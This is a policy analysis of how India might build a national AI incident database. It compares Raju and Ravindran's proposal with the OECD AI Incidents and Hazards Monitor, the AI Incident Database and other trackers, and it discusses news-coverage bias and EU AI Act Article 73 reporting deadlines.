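In the last step, the incident team reviews the response and updates the record. The team and the regulator would decide the terms for closing or reopening a case. For example, they might require an organisation to flag a faulty model, and let it use the model again once it had fixed the fault and told people about the repair.

The case might be closed too early, once the software works again. The response note has fields for the organisation's costs and the effect on its business, but none for whether the people harmed have been repaid. The pension case should stay open until the department has paid the 24 million rupees it owes and confirmed that the refused pensioners can now pass the check. Raju and Ravindran would also give responsible entities a credit score for resolving incidents promptly and effectively, and repayment should count toward that score.

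### The quarterly review

Every quarter, the incident team would tell a panel of experts which types of incident were most common, how many cases organisations had resolved and whether any new kinds of harm had appeared. The experts would recommend actions or policies, and the public would get a summary.

After the pension case, the experts could recommend that no department stop a welfare payment because of a failed face match alone, and that vendors test every threshold change on elderly users before releasing it. If the same quarter's records showed similar refusals of food rations in two other states, they would have good grounds to propose these rules for all welfare schemes.

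They would also need to know how many people the software checks to judge how bad it is, but neither the reporting form nor the incident note has a field for this. If the department checks 100,000 pensioners, 12,000 wrong refusals are 12% of them, and the system is unfit for use. If it checks 10 million, the same number is only 0.12%, and a reliable manual check for those refused might be enough.

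Uneven reporting would distort the data further. Raju and Ravindran give the example of an application that serves 10 regions, only 4 or 5 of which report incidents. A district with active volunteers would look worse than one where pensioners went without money but didn't report it. The experts could correct for this by asking for spot checks in districts that had reported nothing.

Raju and Ravindran don't say who must act on the review's recommendations. A ministry could ignore them without giving a reason, so the government should require a public reply to each one by a fixed date.

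## What the OECD monitor and other trackers do differently

The Indian database would depend heavily on reports from people and companies. Most existing trackers avoid this dependence by taking their records from the news. The largest is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. It held about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, up from about 18,935 on 10 November, an increase of roughly 29 a day.

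### How the OECD monitor turns news into records

OECD AIM starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, OECD AIM takes the events that involve concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition, about 1,000 a day.

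Language models then sort the events. In the version the OECD described in 2025, a small OpenAI model read a summary of each event and discarded those that seemed irrelevant. A larger model labelled the rest as incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible harm) or unrelated events. The models then labelled each article separately, and the event took the most common label. For example, if the summary of a robotaxi event suggested that somebody was hurt, but two of the three articles about it described only a risk of injury, the event was labelled a hazard.

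Another model wrote the title and summary and filled in details such as the country, severity and type of harm. It worked from three articles by different outlets, which the software chose based on each outlet's ranking in its own country. To catch duplicates, the software converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and found the ten existing records with the most similar numbers. A model then decided whether any of them belonged with the new record.

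The system adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably form a separate event, so a crash in March and the court case about it in September could appear as two incidents.

Raju and Ravindran criticised this method in October 2025 because language models can mislabel incidents and misclassify harms. Records from late 2026 support them:

- Bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a romance scammer who had used AI-generated photographs. He lost nothing, but the software labelled the case an incident.
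- The summary of a record from Hyderabad describes "significant financial fraud" by hackers using AI agents. The software labelled it a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.
- A fall in the price of Bitcoin, which investors' fears about AI and encryption had set off, appears twice on the same day.

The hazards are a bigger problem for anyone who wants early warnings. Of the eight records listed for 5 December, the software labelled five as hazards. They included warnings from the head of MI6 and from an investor in Anthropic, and an item that combined Samsung's plan to show a humanoid robot with two stories from China. None of these described an AI system nearly hurting anyone, so a regulator could not treat the hazard count as a count of near misses.

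Even an accurate classifier could add many false records, because so few of the daily events belong in the monitor. If about 30 of the 1,000 belong and the software wrongly admits 1% of the other 970, it adds about 10 false records a day, or a quarter of the records added. The OECD doesn't independently verify the news it uses, and its description of the method gives no accuracy figures for the language models. It did test the software it used before November 2024, which identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. The OECD has been relabelling the records from that period. Until it finishes, a trend that crosses November 2024 may reflect the change of software.

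### A common form for reports

The OECD's common reporting framework is separate from OECD AIM, which is a collection of records. The framework lists the fields that a report should contain, whoever collects it. Perset, Aranda and Rispal set it out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). They gathered 88 possible fields from four sources, including OECD AIM, the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29 and made seven mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was related to the incident, who is reporting it, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

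The form's country and date fields are optional, which wouldn't work for an Indian system that had to route each report to the right state and regulator. But Perset and colleagues expect national authorities to adapt the form, including by making more fields mandatory. India should also make supporting material optional, both in its version of this form and in Raju and Ravindran's.

Raju and Ravindran's objection that the framework doesn't capture technical details about a system's design, implementation and intended use is only partly right. The form asks whether the incident was linked to the training data, the model, the interaction of several AI systems or use in an unintended way. It also has fields for the system's task, its level of autonomy and the steps needed to reproduce the fault. However, a user who has been refused a loan can't provide these details. A company might be able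 to, but all of these fields are optional, and several allow only a short answer.

Their complaint that the trackers ignore differences between sectors is stronger. OECD AIM labels each record by industry, and the framework uses a standard international list of industries, so a bank supervisor can find the financial cases. But the form has no field for the kind of loan or the reason for a refusal. India would have to add such fields sector by sector, as the draft telecom schema does for networks.

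They also found that every tracker used its own reporting process, which made the results hard to combine. Formats have converged a little since then, and OECD AIM's records now include several of the framework's fields, such as the business function and the level of autonomy. But even with a shared format, two trackers' counts aren't comparable if one includes warnings about the future and the other doesn't.

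The framework has a field for how widely the organisation has deployed the system, from a pilot project to use across several countries. The Indian design doesn't record how many people a system serves, and this field would give it a rough measure.

The OECD planned to let people use this form to submit reports to OECD AIM. In December 2026, the OECD still described the site as an "automated media discourse monitor".

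### Four other trackers

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, also relies heavily on news but has people review each case before adding it. Anyone can submit an incident or download the whole database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents from May to July, which brought the numbering to 1,618. That is fewer than two a day, compared with 29 for OECD AIM. Human review probably explains part of the difference, and OECD AIM's inclusion of many hazards explains another part.

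AIAAIC, which listed few Indian incidents, combines automated searches with reports from people. Raju and Ravindran note that it leaves out geopolitical issues, legislation and some other technologies such as blockchain, and they think this could cause it to miss incidents.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents from the AI Incident Database by MIT's classification of AI risks and charts the results. It collects no incidents of its own, so adding the two totals would count the same events twice. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* describes a language-model tool for this kind of sorting. The tool rates severity in a separate step, without the commentary in the original reports, because its developers found that commentary contributed to errors. It also stores a short reason for every decision so that a person can trace a mistake.

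MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, has a different kind of scheme, in which companies and others share anonymised incidents within a defined community. The form is open to anyone online, but Raju and Ravindran point out that a member of the public wouldn't know enough about the AI system to complete it. A closed scheme can collect failures that a company would never describe to a journalist, but outsiders can't check the records or learn from them. MITRE's scheme closely resembles Raju and Ravindran's plan to start India's database with a group of trusted reporters.

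None of these trackers can compel a company to report an incident or hand over its logs. Raju and Ravindran blame under-reporting on the lack of mandatory reporting, and nothing has changed on this point since they wrote.

### What news coverage leaves out

A tracker that relies on news reports records a harm only if somebody notices it, a journalist writes about it and the tracker finds the article. Suppose automated checks wrongly refuse food rations to 1,000 people in rural Odisha and 100 in Delhi. If journalists cover one in 200 of the Odisha cases and one in 10 of the Delhi cases, a tracker that finds every article will record 5 cases from Odisha and 10 from Delhi. Delhi will appear to have twice as many wrongful refusals as Odisha, although Odisha had ten times as many as Delhi.

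In the AI Incident Database, for example, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, and at least eight concern India, which has more than 1.4 billion. Earlier in the year, Atherton had searched news and fact-checking services in the Balkans and found incidents that the database had missed. He explains that reports about Kosovo's election later led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, and writes that the public record is "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

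The same kind of search in Hindi, Tamil or Odia would probably find many more Indian cases. OECD AIM now appears to draw on some sources in languages other than English, since a December record on insider trading in China includes a Chinese term. But it relies on outlets that it considers reputable and international, so it is less likely to include a story that only a district newspaper has covered. Research on news coverage can have the same limitation. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers India as one of six countries, but uses only articles in English.

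Six of the eight Indian cases involve faked images, video or voices. In one, a man in Indore lost 183,000 rupees after a cloned voice impersonated a relative. Of the other two cases, one concerns the handling of students' data, and the other concerns a tribunal that reportedly relied on precedents an AI system had invented. None concerns an automated system that wrongly refused someone a public service. Deepfakes of politicians and celebrities attract news coverage because the victim is famous and the evidence is easy to show. A pensioner turned away at a counter is much less likely to become news, so a risk classification based on these records would give too much weight to deepfakes.

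Trends have a similar problem. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share also falls when journalists write more about new products or stock prices, so the decline doesn't show that AI is becoming safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks how attention moves between them. This is a reasonable use of the data as long as readers don't treat media attention as a measure of harm.

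If the database team starts searching India's regional press, its incident count will jump. The database should therefore store the date of each incident, the date the team recorded it and how the team found it. An analyst could then tell whether the count rose because harm had increased or because the team had begun searching more sources, such as Odia newspapers.

### A legal duty in the European Union

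A legal duty to report could reveal failures that never reach a newspaper. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. Raju and Ravindran mention only that its time limits vary with the severity of the harm. According to *Article 73 reporting of serious incidents*, a provider must report immediately after it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident.

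The worst cases have shorter limits of 10 days if the system may have caused a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

If the welfare department in the pension example had learned of the wrongful refusals on 5 April, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 20 April, before the second missed payment. But Article 73's time limits apply to reporting the problem, so India would still need a separate deadline for paying people.

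The duty isn't yet producing a supply of reports. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

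Article 73 is in a separate chapter of the Act, on monitoring systems after they reach the market, so it may formally take effect on a different date. Even so, companies are unlikely to have to file incident reports before December 2027, because the duty covers only high-risk systems and the law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the duties for such systems.

One reason for the delay is that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that would oversee the Act, as Forkast reported. This is relevant to India because a duty to report is useless if nobody is ready to receive the reports. The amendment also gives the EU's central AI Office a larger role, including receiving some serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). India could similarly let its national body take reports in sectors without a regulator.

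Under the European Commission's draft guidance, companies in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules would use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights and report everything else under the existing rules. An Indian bank could likewise keep reporting cyberattacks to CERT-In and send cases of biased lending to the AI database, without filing every incident twice.

A reporting duty modelled on Article 73 would still not cover most of the Indian cases in the AI Incident Database, since a voice-cloning tool probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act. But it would be more likely to catch the wrongful refusals that journalists miss, so India needs both mandatory reports and news coverage.

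### What India could borrow and what it would have to build

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, questioned whether India needed its own database. In its comments on the subcommittee report, it noted that many bodies already keep AI incident databases and advised MeitY to use existing global resources "instead of inventing new ones".

This is good advice for public information. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database listed a case in which facial verification failures reportedly disrupted access to social grants in South Africa. An Indian department planning face checks for pensions could already learn from that case. Raju and Ravindran partly agree, since their software would also search other incident databases.

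But the South African record exists because the failure became public. Unlike a foreign non-profit organisation, a national system could obtain reports that companies would share only in confidence, and reports from villages that no journalist visits. With legal authority, it could also demand the software's logs and ask the company what it had changed.

India could therefore borrow the public part of the system. It could adopt the OECD's fields, with the changes above, and use OECD AIM and the AI Incident Database to find cases for its own staff to check. It could copy Atherton's method of searching one region's press at a time, and adapt the reporting template that the European Commission drafted in 2025. It has little reason to build another news monitor for English-language media.

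The institutions are harder to copy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven decisions a designer must make, including who sends and receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. India would have to settle these in its own law. It would also have to pay staff who can take complaints by phone in Odia, visit payment offices and read vendors' logs.

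The database should keep imported news records separate from reports that companies were required to file. If it counted them together, a month of heavy press coverage would look like a month of unusual harm.
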